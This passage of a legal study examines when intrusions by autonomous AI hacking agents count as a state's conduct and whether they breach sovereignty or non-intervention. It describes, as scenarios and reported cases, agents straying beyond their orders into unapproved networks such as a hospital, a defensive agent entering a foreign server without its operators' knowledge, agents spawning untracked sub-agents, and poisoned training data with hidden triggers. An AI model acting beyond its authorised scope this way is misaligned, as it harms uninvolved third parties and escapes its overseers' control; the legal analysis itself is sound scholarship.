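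| 5 | A person or entity that is not an organ but has legal power "to exercise elements of the governmental authority" | The person or entity acts in that capacity in the particular instance | Rule 15 |
| 7 | The organs, persons and entities in Articles 4 and 5 | They act in that capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions | Commentary to Rule 15 |
| 8 | A person or group of persons | They in fact act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying out the conduct | Rule 17 |
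| 11 | Anyone whose conduct is not otherwise attributable to the state | The state "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own, and only to that extent | Rule 17 |

Rule 16 follows Article 6 and concerns an organ that one state lends to another. It applies only if the borrowing state takes over exclusive direction and control of the organ, so it would not cover an ally that runs its own agents in support of a partner's operation.

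The term "organ" is broad enough to cover both a military cyber command and a provincial tax office. A state can't avoid Article 4 by leaving a body off its official list, because a team that depends completely on the state can be an organ in fact. Chen and colleagues give the example of an emergency team that combines government institutions with a private security company, while the state keeps full authority over the team's activities.

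Article 5 covers a company only if domestic law gives it public powers, perhaps through a statute, an executive order or a contract. A general permission for businesses to hit back at hackers would not be enough. But when the company is using those powers, the victim need not show that the government controlled the particular act.

Article 11 requires the government, at its highest level, to clearly and explicitly adopt the conduct as its own. Praising a hacker's work or quietly benefiting from it is not enough.

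### Effective control and overall control

Most disputes about proxies are about what "control" means in Article 8. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and supplied. The Court refused Nicaragua's request to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but reasoned that the contras could have committed their abuses without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

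The Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a different view in *Tadić* (1999), where it held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. Under this test, paying and equipping the group is not sufficient. The state must also help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it need not direct each one. The International Law Commission considered the two cases less opposed than they seemed, because the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide whether a conflict was international, not whether a state was responsible.

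The Court kept the effective control test in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), partly because the overall control test would stretch state responsibility too far. It also held that a state must have given instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, and that general instructions about the group's activities were not enough.

Chen and colleagues call effective control the majority view and cite the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland in support of applying it to cyber operations. They acknowledge the case for overall control, which is that a state can deliberately keep its involvement just below the effective control threshold. But they think it premature to say the law has changed, and point out that many hacker collectives are too loosely organised for the *Tadić* test anyway.

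According to the Tallinn experts, a state with effective control of a cyber operation can start its component activities and order them to stop. A state that merely encourages a hacker group or gives it malware does not have effective control of what the group does next.

### The argument that an agent is an instrument

None of these articles mentions software. Lawyers usually bring AI agents under them by treating an agent as a tool. In premises, the argument runs:

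1. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot itself be an organ, person or entity under the Articles.
2. If something without legal personality acts in an operation, it is an instrument of whoever deploys it.
3. Using an instrument is the conduct of the person or body that deploys it.
4. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state.

The conduct of an agent deployed by a military unit therefore counts as the state's conduct, however freely the agent acts. Samuli Haataja of Griffith University defends a version of this argument in the chapter on attribution in Liivoja and Väljataga's book. Haataja argues that autonomy changes the link between people and software but does not break it, because people give the software its overall goal and it can only act in pursuit of that goal.

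That last claim is doubtful for today's agents, which might drift towards something nobody asked for. But the argument doesn't depend on it. If a gun fires when its owner drops it, the shot still came from the owner's gun. Similarly, an agent that abandons its goal is still the one the unit deployed.

A state could try to defeat the first premise by passing a law that makes software a legal person. A 2016 report in the European Parliament proposed considering whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons", although many critics objected. Haataja replies that people would still have to program such an entity and perhaps register it, and that their link to the state would be enough for attribution. A state also can't use its own law to avoid responsibility for a body that in fact acts as its organ.

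### Actions nobody could foresee

Haataja argues that the act alone is enough to make a state responsible, unless the obligation in question requires intent. This may seem unfair when the state's officials could not have predicted the act. Even the developers of Mayhem, which won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, were often surprised by its decisions about which software flaws to patch.

Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, gives a more cautious answer, that a state deploying an AI system takes on responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. Many consequences are foreseeable, because everyone who deploys such systems knows that they can stray and that outsiders can manipulate them. Marques thinks that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

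If an agent does something that no competent tester would have expected, Haataja would still attribute the act to the state, while Marques might not. Haataja's answer fits the Articles better, since Article 4 contains no test of foreseeability. Marques's limit makes more sense as part of deciding whether the state breached a particular obligation, or how much of the damage it must repair.

A state could also plead *force majeure* under Article 23, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. The excuse isn't available if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk of it. A government that released an agent into foreign networks will struggle to show that neither exception applies.

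### Chains of agents

The operation against Taiwan used up to eight agents at once, and an agent can start others that start more. Eventually no person may know how many are running or what each is doing. Under the instrument argument, the length of this chain does not affect attribution, because the chain contains no other legal person whose act it could be.

The position changes if a military AI agent hires a freelance hacker through an online marketplace. The hacker is a person, so Article 8 applies, and the hacker probably acts on the state's instructions even though software delivered them. If the military agent instead takes over a private company's AI agent, the company's agent becomes another tool, much like a hijacked server. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

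### No human act near the harm

According to the Commission's commentary, an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Bérénice Boutin takes this requirement more seriously than Haataja does. She argues that if a supervisor formally oversees a system but has no real capacity to influence what it does, the supervisor's conduct may not have caused the violation and would then be a poor basis for attribution.

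Boutin's solution is to look for an earlier human act when the operator is not really in control. A soldier who uses image recognition as an aid but can also see the object directly is in control, so the soldier's own conduct is the state's. The person watching an air defence system in automatic mode has little time to intervene, so the relevant acts are the decisions to deploy the system and to set the limits within which it can fire.

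Many systems fall between these examples. For instance, software may recommend a target, and a person may formally approve it too quickly to assess the recommendation. Boutin would base attribution on either the approval or the earlier decision to adopt the system, depending on how much influence that person had. Article 4 applies in either case because the people involved are all members of the armed forces or the government. Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, although there may be one for individuals.

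Boutin's reply establishes attribution, but it can make breach harder to prove. If an obligation requires knowledge or intent, the victim may have to show what officials knew or wanted when they decided to deploy the agent, weeks before the intrusion. The reply therefore works best for obligations that don't depend on state of mind.

### Why the control tests do not fit software

The effective control test does not suit a state's AI agent. Article 8 is about persons and groups of persons, and courts developed the control tests because people have purposes of their own. The contras could commit abuses for their own reasons, so the Court needed a way to separate what they did for the United States from what they did for themselves. An AI agent has no separate legal existence in which it could act on its own account.

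Applying the effective control test to software would also reward carelessness. A state that sent an agent into a closed network and could not recall or stop it might lack effective control, and would then be responsible for less than a state that supervised every step. Haataja considers a proxy that uses such an agent, and avoids the problem by applying the test to the proxy. Under this approach, the agent's effects are attributable to the state if it had effective control of the proxy when the proxy programmed and deployed the agent.

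### A proxy who lets an agent choose the targets

The control tests fit human proxies, but agents make them harder to apply. Suppose an intelligence service asks a contractor to find out a neighbouring government's energy plans. The contractor gives that goal to an agent, which breaks into the nuclear safety regulator, though nobody at the service or the contractor chose that target.

The neighbour will struggle to prove effective control, because the service did not direct this intrusion and may not have known about it. It would do better to rely on the instructions, though lawyers disagree about how specific these must be. Chen and colleagues think they need not be particularly detailed. James Crawford, the Commission's former special rapporteur on state responsibility, went further. In a passage that Haataja quotes, he wrote that when instructions are ambiguous or open-ended, acts incidental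 to the task or "conceivably within its expressed ambit" may be attributable to the state. Breaking into an energy regulator is well within the ambit of a request to learn about energy policy.

*Bosnian Genocide* makes attribution difficult here because it requires instructions for each operation. The service gave instructions for the espionage campaign but not for this intrusion, so the requirement is met only if the whole campaign counts as one operation.

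The second reading seems better. Contractors' employees have always chosen some targets themselves in pursuing a goal, and a target chosen by an agent is no further removed from the order. The first reading would also encourage states to keep their orders vague. Agents make vague orders much more useful, because a one-sentence order can now lead to dozens of intrusions that would once have required a team and a list of targets.

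The service must still give the contractor an instruction. If it merely pays the contractor without giving one, the neighbour can't rely on Article 8. GTG-10007's operators set categories of target and let agents extend the list, which would raise this problem if someone established that a government had given the operators their task.

Switching to the overall control test would help the neighbour in some cases, because a state can help plan and supervise a campaign without choosing its targets. But the test is for organised groups, and a contractor with two employees and a hundred agents may not qualify as one, since the agents are equipment and can't be members.

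### Whether a tool can exceed its instructions

The classic case on unauthorised acts is *Caire*, which a French-Mexican claims commission decided in 1929. Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman and, when they failed, took him to their barracks and later killed him. The commission held Mexico responsible even if the officers had acted against orders, because they had used their status as officers and the means it gave them. Article 7 now states this rule.

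Article 7 applies to an "organ, person or entity", so it does not cover an AI agent that departs from its instructions, because the agent is a tool. Haataja therefore looks only at whether the official using the agent went beyond their authority. Suppose a lieutenant sends an agent into a network that a colonel has approved, and the agent then enters a hospital's network. The lieutenant has obeyed orders. The unit used a tool that went wrong, and the unit's conduct is the state's under Article 4, without relying on Article 7. Article 7 would apply if the lieutenant had deliberately sent the agent into the hospital's network against the colonel's orders.

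A lieutenant who used the agent to steal money for personal gain might be acting privately, and the state would then not be responsible for the theft. Whether the act was private is harder to judge than in *Caire*, because an intrusion has no uniforms or barracks to show that it was official. Haataja suggests that the infrastructure used can indicate this instead. An intrusion through servers known to belong to a state's military will probably look official.

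Some writers would give Article 7 a larger role. Marques cites it to argue that states remain responsible when they use AI. Boutin considers a future in which lawyers treat very advanced AI systems as agents of the state, so that Articles 7 and 8 might apply to the systems themselves. Boutin finds this problematic because it supports the idea that software could have moral agency or legal personality.

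Treating software as a "person" under Article 8 also raises a practical problem, because Article 7 does not extend to Article 8 proxies. For them, the Commission's commentary sets a less strict test: whether the unauthorised act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly went beyond it. A state that persuaded others to treat its software as a "person" could disown the software whenever it strayed far enough, which it can't do with a tool.

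### One intrusion in four versions

An agent operating from State A breaks into a hospital's server in State B and copies patient records. Whether this counts as State A's conduct depends on who deployed the agent and why.

If State A's cyber command orders its AI agent to break into a hospital's network and obtain the medical file of State B's defence minister, and the agent stays within those orders, the intrusion is State A's conduct under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility and Rule 15 of the Tallinn Manual. This is true even if the agent chose the route and the server itself.

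The agent's orders covered only the health ministry, but it found an account that also gave access to the hospital's server. The intrusion is still State A's conduct under Article 4, because the unit deployed the agent. Article 7 leads to the same result. State A never wanted the records. This may matter if the obligation in question requires intent, but it does not affect attribution.

**A contractor under a state programme.** State A has a programme like the one in the US memorandum of August 2026. Its officials approve a company's operation against a fraud group, and the company's agent follows the group's data to the hospital's server. The intrusion is very probably State A's conduct, but which article applies depends on how the programme works.

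The White House text requires operations to be "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its supervision, and subject to its "operational control". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concludes that the companies' conduct would therefore be the government's, though it mainly concerns American law. It also notes some doubt whether the companies will carry out the operations at all, since one passage of the White House text refers to operations by the departments' own personnel. If officials run the agent, State B can rely on Article 4.

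If the company runs the agent, Article 5 fits best, provided that State A's law gives the company public powers. The Tallinn experts give the example of a private company legally authorized to conduct an offensive cyber operation against another state. Article 7 would then cover an employee who went beyond the written approval while doing the government's work.

State A might reply that the company had only a service contract and no public powers. State B could then rely on Article 8, because the written approval and direction amount to an instruction, and entering the hospital's server was incidental to pursuing the group's data. Similarly, if a company under a state's effective control uses a server in a third country without permission, the Tallinn experts would attribute that use to the state, but not the company's decision to collect a business rival's data from the same server. If the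 contractor's employees kept the patient records to sell, the sale would not count as State A's conduct.

**A private company's agent acts without instructions.** An AI developer in State A is testing an agent on a question about health spending, and the agent breaks into the hospital. The break-in is not State A's conduct, because the developer is not a state organ, no law has given it public powers, and no official instructed, directed or controlled it. Owning shares in the developer or buying its models would not be enough to make the break-in State A's conduct. The argument that the agent is an instrument still applies, but it attributes the agent's conduct to the company. On the known facts, the Medicare breach is a case of this kind.

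Under Article 11, the intrusion could still become State A's conduct if State A later adopted it as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had adopted the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, because its leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. State A would have to do something comparable, such as publicly claiming the intrusion and ordering the developer to keep the access open. Even if it did not, it could have breached a separate duty by failing to stop an agent that it knew was operating from its territory.

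## Whether reconnaissance and intrusion by agents break international law

An intrusion that counts as a state's conduct is wrongful only if it breaches one of that state's international obligations. When an operation falls short of force, the victim state usually has to rely on the duty to respect other states' sovereignty or on the ban on intervention. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention*, considers these the rules that cyber operations are most likely to break, whether or not the tools are autonomous. But governments disagree about what sovereignty requires in cyberspace, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule. Whether espionage by an AI agent is lawful therefore usually depends on which view of sovereignty one accepts.

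### The Tallinn rules on sovereignty, espionage and intervention

Rule 4 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. An operation can do this by causing certain effects on the other state's territory, or by interfering with or usurping "inherently governmental functions", which are tasks that only a state may perform or authorise others to perform.

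On the territorial ground, it does not matter whether the affected computers belong to a ministry or a private company. Physical damage or injury is enough if it is more than trivial. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view also counts a permanent loss of functionality, as well as operations that force the victim to replace or physically repair equipment. A 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, for example, affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives. There is no consensus about milder effects.

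Interference with a governmental function requires no damage. If a state's agent finds and disrupts the computers of one candidate's campaign, it interferes with the election even if every machine recovers. A state usurps a function when it does another state's job, for instance by sending an agent into a foreign gang's server to gather evidence without the host state's consent. Schmitt treats this as a clear violation. On his view, the American programme of August 2026 that lets companies enter foreign criminals' computers could also break international law. However, the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) reports that officials who discussed remote searches at a 2022 workshop agreed that the law was unsettled.

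Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but the way a state carries it out might. The rule means only that the purpose of spying does not make an act unlawful; it does not give states permission to spy. If an agent copies a ministry's files and then destroys the server to cover its tracks, the destruction violates sovereignty even though the copying may not. If merely entering a foreign network is a violation, nearly all remote espionage is unlawful because of its method.

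Rule 66 forbids a state to intervene in another state's internal or external affairs, including by cyber means. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice set out two elements of intervention. The operation must use coercion, and it must concern a matter that the victim state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*.

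*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* (Haataja, 2024) describes how the Tallinn experts disagreed about what counts as coercion. Most thought it required forcing a state to act, or to refrain from acting, against its will. A minority thought depriving the state of control over the matter was enough, and Australia has taken a similar view. Altering vote counts is coercive on either definition, but copying the election commission's email is not, because the country can still vote as it likes.

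### How governments divide over sovereignty

In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty was fundamental to international order but denied that it was a standalone rule that a cyber operation could break. The government's position, he said, was that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". On this view, an operation below the threshold of force is unlawful only if it amounts to intervention. Britain reserved its position when NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule.

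*Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) points out that the Tallinn experts unanimously accepted sovereignty as a rule that a state can violate. A growing number of governments agree, but they differ on which cyber operations violate sovereignty.

France has the strictest position on sovereignty of the large cyber powers. Its armed forces ministry declared in 2019 that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty, as does any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means. Haataja interprets the French and Iranian positions as covering any unauthorised penetration of a network. The African Union adopted much the same view in 2024 on behalf of its 55 member states, most of which have not published their own positions. Austria's position, also from 2024, extends this view to industrial espionage.

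Most Western governments that accept the rule require some harmful effect before they call an operation a violation. New Zealand holds that not every unauthorised intrusion, or every effect on a state's territory, is a violation. Japan also takes a middle position, which leaves room for its programme of entering foreign computers to neutralise threats.

The United States has avoided taking a side on whether sovereignty is a standalone rule. A 2017 Pentagon memorandum rejected the idea, and the department's general counsel expressed some sympathy with the British view in 2020. In its official 2021 position, the United States accepted only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

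Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, attributes these choices to national interest. A strict rule protects a state against foreign intruders but restricts its own spies, so countries that hack a lot tend to dislike it. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African view because so many states now support it. Although states keep breaking into one another's networks, Kurosaki argues that a breach does not weaken a rule if the state denies the conduct instead of claiming a right to it. China, for example, denied carrying out the 2015 theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

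This explains the intruders' behaviour better than their victims'. After the 2015 theft, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". Such reactions from victims make it hard to show that states believe the law forbids these operations. The African Union's position is strong evidence of what its members think the law is, but the states that conduct the most cyber operations have mostly not accepted it.

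The tests that governments have published for sovereignty depend on access, effects or coercion, and can cover an agent without mentioning one. Governments have largely dealt with AI in other documents. Kurosaki observes that policy on "sovereign AI" and the law of cyber sovereignty have developed largely separately. In June 2026, for instance, the Five Eyes intelligence partners warned that frontier models would transform cyber operations within months, but did not give a legal basis for responding when a hostile state targets the infrastructure those models depend on.

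Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests in EJIL: Talk! that when governments designate AI systems as critical infrastructure, as Britain did with data centres in 2024, the designation might affect how obligations of sovereignty apply, even though it is a matter of domestic law. It would presumably be most useful to a state arguing that an operation interfered with its governmental functions, if the state could show that it needed a particular data centre to collect taxes or run an election.

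### Scanning, entry, theft and access kept for later

An agent that scans a foreign ministry's public servers from outside to find out which software they run is very unlikely to break any of these rules. It has not entered any system, so even the African Union's ban on unauthorised access does not apply. France's reference to "any effects" could cover a scan heavy enough to slow a server, although no government seems to have complained of a violation on that basis. Agents make accidental slowdowns more likely because they can send requests much faster than a person can.

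France and the African Union treat an agent's entry into a system as a violation in itself. Britain would not consider entry alone unlawful, and most governments with positions in between would look at what the agent did next. At the Estonian workshop, some participants thought remote access with malicious intent was enough for a violation, while others thought access to data was too low a threshold. Intrusions tend to leave small changes, such as a new account or a test file. If changes that small counted as effects, almost any intrusion would in practice meet a threshold based on effects.

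Stealing data usually leaves the victim's system working normally, so it falls below the effects threshold. If Anthropic is right that China sponsored GTG-1002, then in the French and African view each successful intrusion breached the sovereignty of the country where the hacked machine was located. In the British view none did, and the effects-based governments would probably agree with Britain unless the agents had broken something.

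Kurosaki finds this hard to defend when the stolen data are the weights of an advanced AI model. Kurosaki argues that stolen personnel records reveal information about a government's capabilities, whereas model weights are themselves a capability. But the developer still has its copy, so its computers have lost no function, and Britain could hardly show that the thief had coerced it into a policy. States that want protection for their own AI companies may therefore have to accept a rule that restricts their spies. Wanting that protection is a good reason for them to change position, but it does not show that the law has already changed.

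Kurosaki's case of data poisoning is harder to address under the effects-based view. An intruder corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns hidden behaviour, but the model may work normally for months until a trigger appears. A lawyer could argue that it lost functionality on the day of the poisoning, but might be unable to prove this before the harm occurred.

Whether an intrusion breaks international law can also depend on what the agent does with the data. If a state had been behind the forged tax certificates in the Mexican breaches, Mexico could have argued that the forgery interfered with or usurped the tax authority's work, even if no server was damaged.

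The last case is an intruder that stays in a network so that a state can use the access later. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States accuses of preparing sabotage for China, did this in American critical infrastructure. Participants at the Estonian workshop could not agree on whether dormant malware violates sovereignty, or on whether the answer should depend on what the malware could do if activated. The second question is harder to answer for an agent left in a power company's network. A lawyer can learn what malware would do by examining its code, but an agent might not choose its method until it receives an order.

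Keeping access is not normally coercive either, but it could become so if the state revealed the access and made a demand, for example by threatening to cut off a capital's electricity unless the government left an alliance.

The table sets out the likely answers, assuming that the agent causes no damage and attaches no demand.

| Act | British view | Effects-based view | French and African view |
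|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning from outside | Lawful | Lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
| Silent entry | Lawful | Probably lawful | Violates sovereignty |
| Data theft | Lawful | Probably lawful, unless it interferes with a governmental function | Violates sovereignty |
| Access kept for later use | Lawful | Disputed | Violates sovereignty |

"Lawful" here means only that an act does not break these rules of international law. The same acts are still crimes in most countries, and a government may still expel diplomats or impose sanctions over them.

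### Thousands of intrusions below the threshold

An agent can enter ten thousand servers almost as easily as ten. Suppose a state's agent enters ten thousand systems in one foreign country, copies a little data from each and damages none of them. France would consider the first entry a violation, so the number would affect only how serious the case was. Britain would still look for coercion. The number matters most to governments that find a violation only when an operation has certain effects, because no single entry reaches their threshold.

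One argument for counting the intrusions together is that the state gave one order to one agent, so it seems artificial to divide the operation into ten thousand separate acts just because the victim's computers have ten thousand owners. Counting them separately could also let a state avoid responsibility by splitting a large operation into many small intrusions, which agents make easy. The burden on the victim country also grows with scale, since thousands of organisations may have to take systems offline, check their data and reset every password.

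The United States made a complaint of this kind in 2021 about Russia's compromise of SolarWinds, an American software company whose customers included government agencies. The White House cited the exposure of more than 16,000 computer systems and the high cost of cleaning up, but did not call the intrusion itself a violation of sovereignty.

The first argument against counting intrusions together is that if the rule requires a loss of functionality and each intrusion causes none, ten thousand intrusions also cause none. This applies to intrusions that only copy data silently. Ten thousand five-minute outages, however, might add up to a serious disruption, because each causes some of the harm the rule requires.

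The Articles on State Responsibility offer limited support for the aggregation argument. Article 15 covers breaches consisting of a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The International Law Commission had in mind obligations concerning patterns of conduct, such as the prohibitions of genocide and apartheid. Rule 4 does not define a violation of sovereignty as a pattern of conduct.

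The victim must also prove that the incidents belong to one operation by one state, which is hard because groups that use the same agent software can look alike. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs records a discussion of whether events that are lawful separately might together be a violation. Participants warned that governments in a crisis may assume that unrelated events are connected. If the ten thousand systems are spread over thirty countries, each country can presumably count only the intrusions on its own territory.

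The better view is that effects can be added up if they come from one operation, fall on one state and are of a kind that the rule already covers. A state whose agent knocked hundreds of local tax offices offline for an hour each in the week of a filing deadline should not escape responsibility because each outage was short. Adding up silent thefts of data, however, would make large-scale espionage unlawful but not small-scale espionage, and no government seems to have proposed that distinction.

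The cost of cleaning up after an intrusion is the hardest effect to classify. If ten thousand companies have to replace equipment to remove an intruder, the victim state could rely on the view that forced replacement violates sovereignty, but it probably could not if they only change passwords and spend a week checking logs.

Adding operations together makes more sense for intervention, because coercion depends on purpose. A government might demand that its neighbour drop a tariff, then have an agent interrupt a different port or customs office each day until the neighbour complies. No single interruption would force it to comply, but together they might. Workshop participants discussed whether a demand made in the first incident could also apply to the later ones. It should, provided the victim can show that the same state was behind them all.

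### Whether the state must have meant it

When an agent does something its state did not want, whether the state has broken international law depends on the particular rule, because the Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of fault. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. Schmitt points out that a rule can also require intent by implication.

Schmitt argues that a state cannot deny intent just because its tool was autonomous, since people chose to use it. If an intelligence service sends an agent to disable a railway's signals, the service intends that result even if the agent works out every step. Intent is difficult to judge only when the agent produces a result that nobody at the service wanted.

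**Sovereignty.** The Tallinn experts agreed that a state violates sovereignty if its operation has the relevant consequences, even if it did not intend them. Schmitt imagines a state using an autonomous tool to map a foreign network, which is ordinary espionage, but the tool unexpectedly damages the system. Schmitt and Haataja would both hold the state responsible for a violation. Governments may be less sure. The officials at the Estonian workshop compared the problem to a lost aircraft straying into foreign airspace, and did not agree on whether intent mattered.

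Schmitt's argument for strictness is persuasive when applied to agents. The less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sense it makes for the state to bear the risk of error. If a breach required intent, a government could lower its legal risk by giving agents vaguer orders and supervising them less.

**Intervention.** Schmitt and Haataja both require intent for intervention, because coercion implies a purpose. In another of Schmitt's examples, a state uses autonomous tools to steal vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The theft disrupts the country's response to the pandemic, but it is not intervention because the state that stole the research did not intend the delay.

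Haataja adds that the state need not intend the exact technical result. In Haataja's example, the makers of an "AI Stuxnet" tell it to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment but let it choose the method. If it damages the plant in a way they never imagined, they have still intervened in Iran's affairs, because they meant to deprive Iran of a choice. If it also damages a plant in a third country, they have not intervened there, though they may have violated that country's sovereignty.

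This suggests how to treat agents that invent coercive methods. Suppose a state orders an agent to make a neighbour abandon a trade policy, and the agent chooses to lock the customs service's files. Rule 66 applies because the state intended the coercion and left only the means to the agent. If the state asked only for copies of the trade ministry's plans and the agent locked the files to delay discovery, the state did not intend coercion, so Rule 66 would not apply. The victim would have to rely on sovereignty, which would not help against a government that accepts the British view.

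A Lawfare article on algorithms that distort public debate raises the question of whether the law should treat harmful outcomes like interference even when nobody intended them. The same question could be asked about agents. If intervention did not require intent, the British position would be less permissive, but many accidents would also lead to accusations that a foreign government had tried to dictate policy.

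**Force.** Which cyber operations amount to force is a separate matter. If one does, lawyers disagree about whether the state must have intended to use force. Haataja thinks not. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, reports that most commentators on the subject require intent, and distinguishes three versions of the requirement:

- **Specific intent:** the state meant to use force against the target it hit.
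- **Hostile intent:** the state meant to use force against the country it hit, even if it hit the wrong target there.
- **General intent:** the state meant to use force against someone, even if it hit a different country.

Most commentators who have examined the question in detail favour the hostile intent test. Under that test, a state that launches a destructive agent at one country and cripples another has not broken the ban on force towards the second. If an agent sent only to copy files wrecks the network instead, its state has not broken the ban under any of the three tests, because it never meant to use force at all. Espionage is the most common task that states are known to give agents, so an intent requirement would leave a large gap in the ban.

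Buchan rejects the view that a state breaches the ban on force only if it acts intentionally. The best-known precedent is from 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had an outdated map. Supporters of an intent requirement stress that China did not accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that China condemned the bombing as unlawful "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the UN Charter. Diplomats at an emergency meeting do not always choose their legal terms carefully, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

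Recent national positions are better evidence. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", which suggests that intent is not necessary. Buchan found no national position that requires intent or negligence, although a US legal adviser listed intent in 2012 as one factor among several. Haataja and Buchan seem to have the better argument.

### Mistakes and harm nobody foresaw

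If intent is unnecessary, a state might still plead that it made an honest mistake, such as believing when it acted that a server belonged to an enemy's army. A separate defence would be that nobody could have foreseen that its act would cause the harm.

Schmitt thinks an honest and reasonable mistake should not excuse a violation of sovereignty. A state owes reparation only for a wrongful act, so if the mistake excused the act, the innocent victim would have to pay for the damage. A mistake can affect whether an act counts as unlawful intervention, because it may show that the state did not intend to coerce. Schmitt accepts that the law is unsettled and that human rights law and the law of armed conflict make some allowance for reasonable mistakes.

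Police face a similar problem when they search cloud data without knowing which country the server is in. At the Estonian workshop, one participant suggested that an investigator who does not know the location is not consciously violating anyone's sovereignty. Another proposal was to treat the search as a breach even if the host state knew nothing about it. An agent that uses stolen passwords to move from one cloud account to the next will constantly face this uncertainty, and may cross several borders before anyone checks where the servers are.

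The specialists disagree about unforeseeable harm. Schmitt would find a breach of sovereignty even if nobody could have predicted the consequences. Haataja similarly holds a state responsible for force that results from a programming error or an unforeseen interaction. Buchan also rejects a fault requirement for force, but requires causation. This means that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, and that the link between them is close enough for responsibility to be fair.

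States describe the required causal link between an operation and the harm in different ways. Norway looks for a direct link, the United States asks whether the operation "proximately" resulted in the harm, and Australia, New Zealand and the African Union refer to expected effects. Buchan insists that a test of reasonable expectation has nothing to do with negligence, because it doesn't depend on whether the state took proper precautions. In practice, though, both tests would excuse states whose agents did something that no reasonable government would have expected.

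Buchan's argument is about force, but it could extend to the territorial ground of sovereignty, which also depends on effects. The result would then depend largely on how precisely a state must have been able to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could predict that an agent would enter a particular hospital through a forgotten account, but it is much easier to predict that an agent with stolen passwords and a broad goal will enter some system that nobody approved. If a state must have been able to foresee the exact route, it will have an excuse almost every time it uses an agent, since people use agents for their ability to choose their own routes.

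The general kind of harm is therefore the more sensible test. Marques similarly treats Stuxnet's spread to computers well beyond its target as foreseeable, because that risk is inherent in self-spreading malware. After the unordered intrusions of 2026, a government can hardly claim that no one had thought an agent might break into the wrong system.

### A defensive agent in a third country

These rules can be applied to van Benthem's example in EJIL: Talk! of a defensive model that acts against another state without its operators' knowledge. Suppose State A's cyber agency uses an agent to protect the tax authority. Attackers reach the authority through a hijacked server at a haulage company in State C. The agent leaves its own network, enters the company's server and looks for the attackers, while its operators believe it is only blocking traffic.

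The agency is an organ of State A, so the agent's conduct is attributable to State A. While the agent only blocked traffic within the tax authority's network, it affected no other state's territory and broke no rule. When it entered the server in State C, it moved from passive to active defence, and whether that was lawful depends on what it did there.

If the agent only read the logs to trace the attackers, few states would call its entry a violation. Haataja reaches this conclusion about "Chaos", an imaginary defensive program that traces a hostile operation to its source. France and the African Union would presumably disagree, since the agent entered without permission. In their view, the operators' ignorance would not excuse State A, at least if entry is a breach even when unintended.

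Suppose instead that the agent deletes the attackers' tools and permanently disables the company's dispatch system. On the effects-based view, State A has now violated State C's sovereignty. It had no quarrel with State C and did not know the agent was there, but the rule does not require hostility or knowledge. On the British view, there is no breach unless the damage amounts to a use of force, because State A did not intend to coerce State C.

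State A might plead that the agent mistook the server for the attackers' own, but Schmitt would reject that plea. State A might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the entry, but attackers routinely work through hijacked machines in other countries, so an agent able to pursue them could be expected to enter one. The argument would be stronger if State A had taken real steps to confine the agent to its own network and the agent got out through a flaw that competent testers had missed. Schmitt would still find a breach in that case, though there might be none under Buchan's approach to causation if it were extended to sovereignty.

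State A may have a separate justification if it was responding to an emergency, but it would have to establish that justification. Its ignorance also ends when somebody reads the agent's log. If the operators learn in the morning that the agent is inside the company's server and leave it running, they have chosen to continue the intrusion.

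## What states must do about agents operating from their territory

When a private company's agent breaks into a foreign ministry's network, the victim state can seldom treat the intrusion as the act of another state. It may still have a complaint against the state where the agent ran, if that state knew about the operation and let it continue. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take feasible measures against harmful operations that it knows are under way from its territory.

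### From the Corfu Channel to Tallinn Rules 6 and 7

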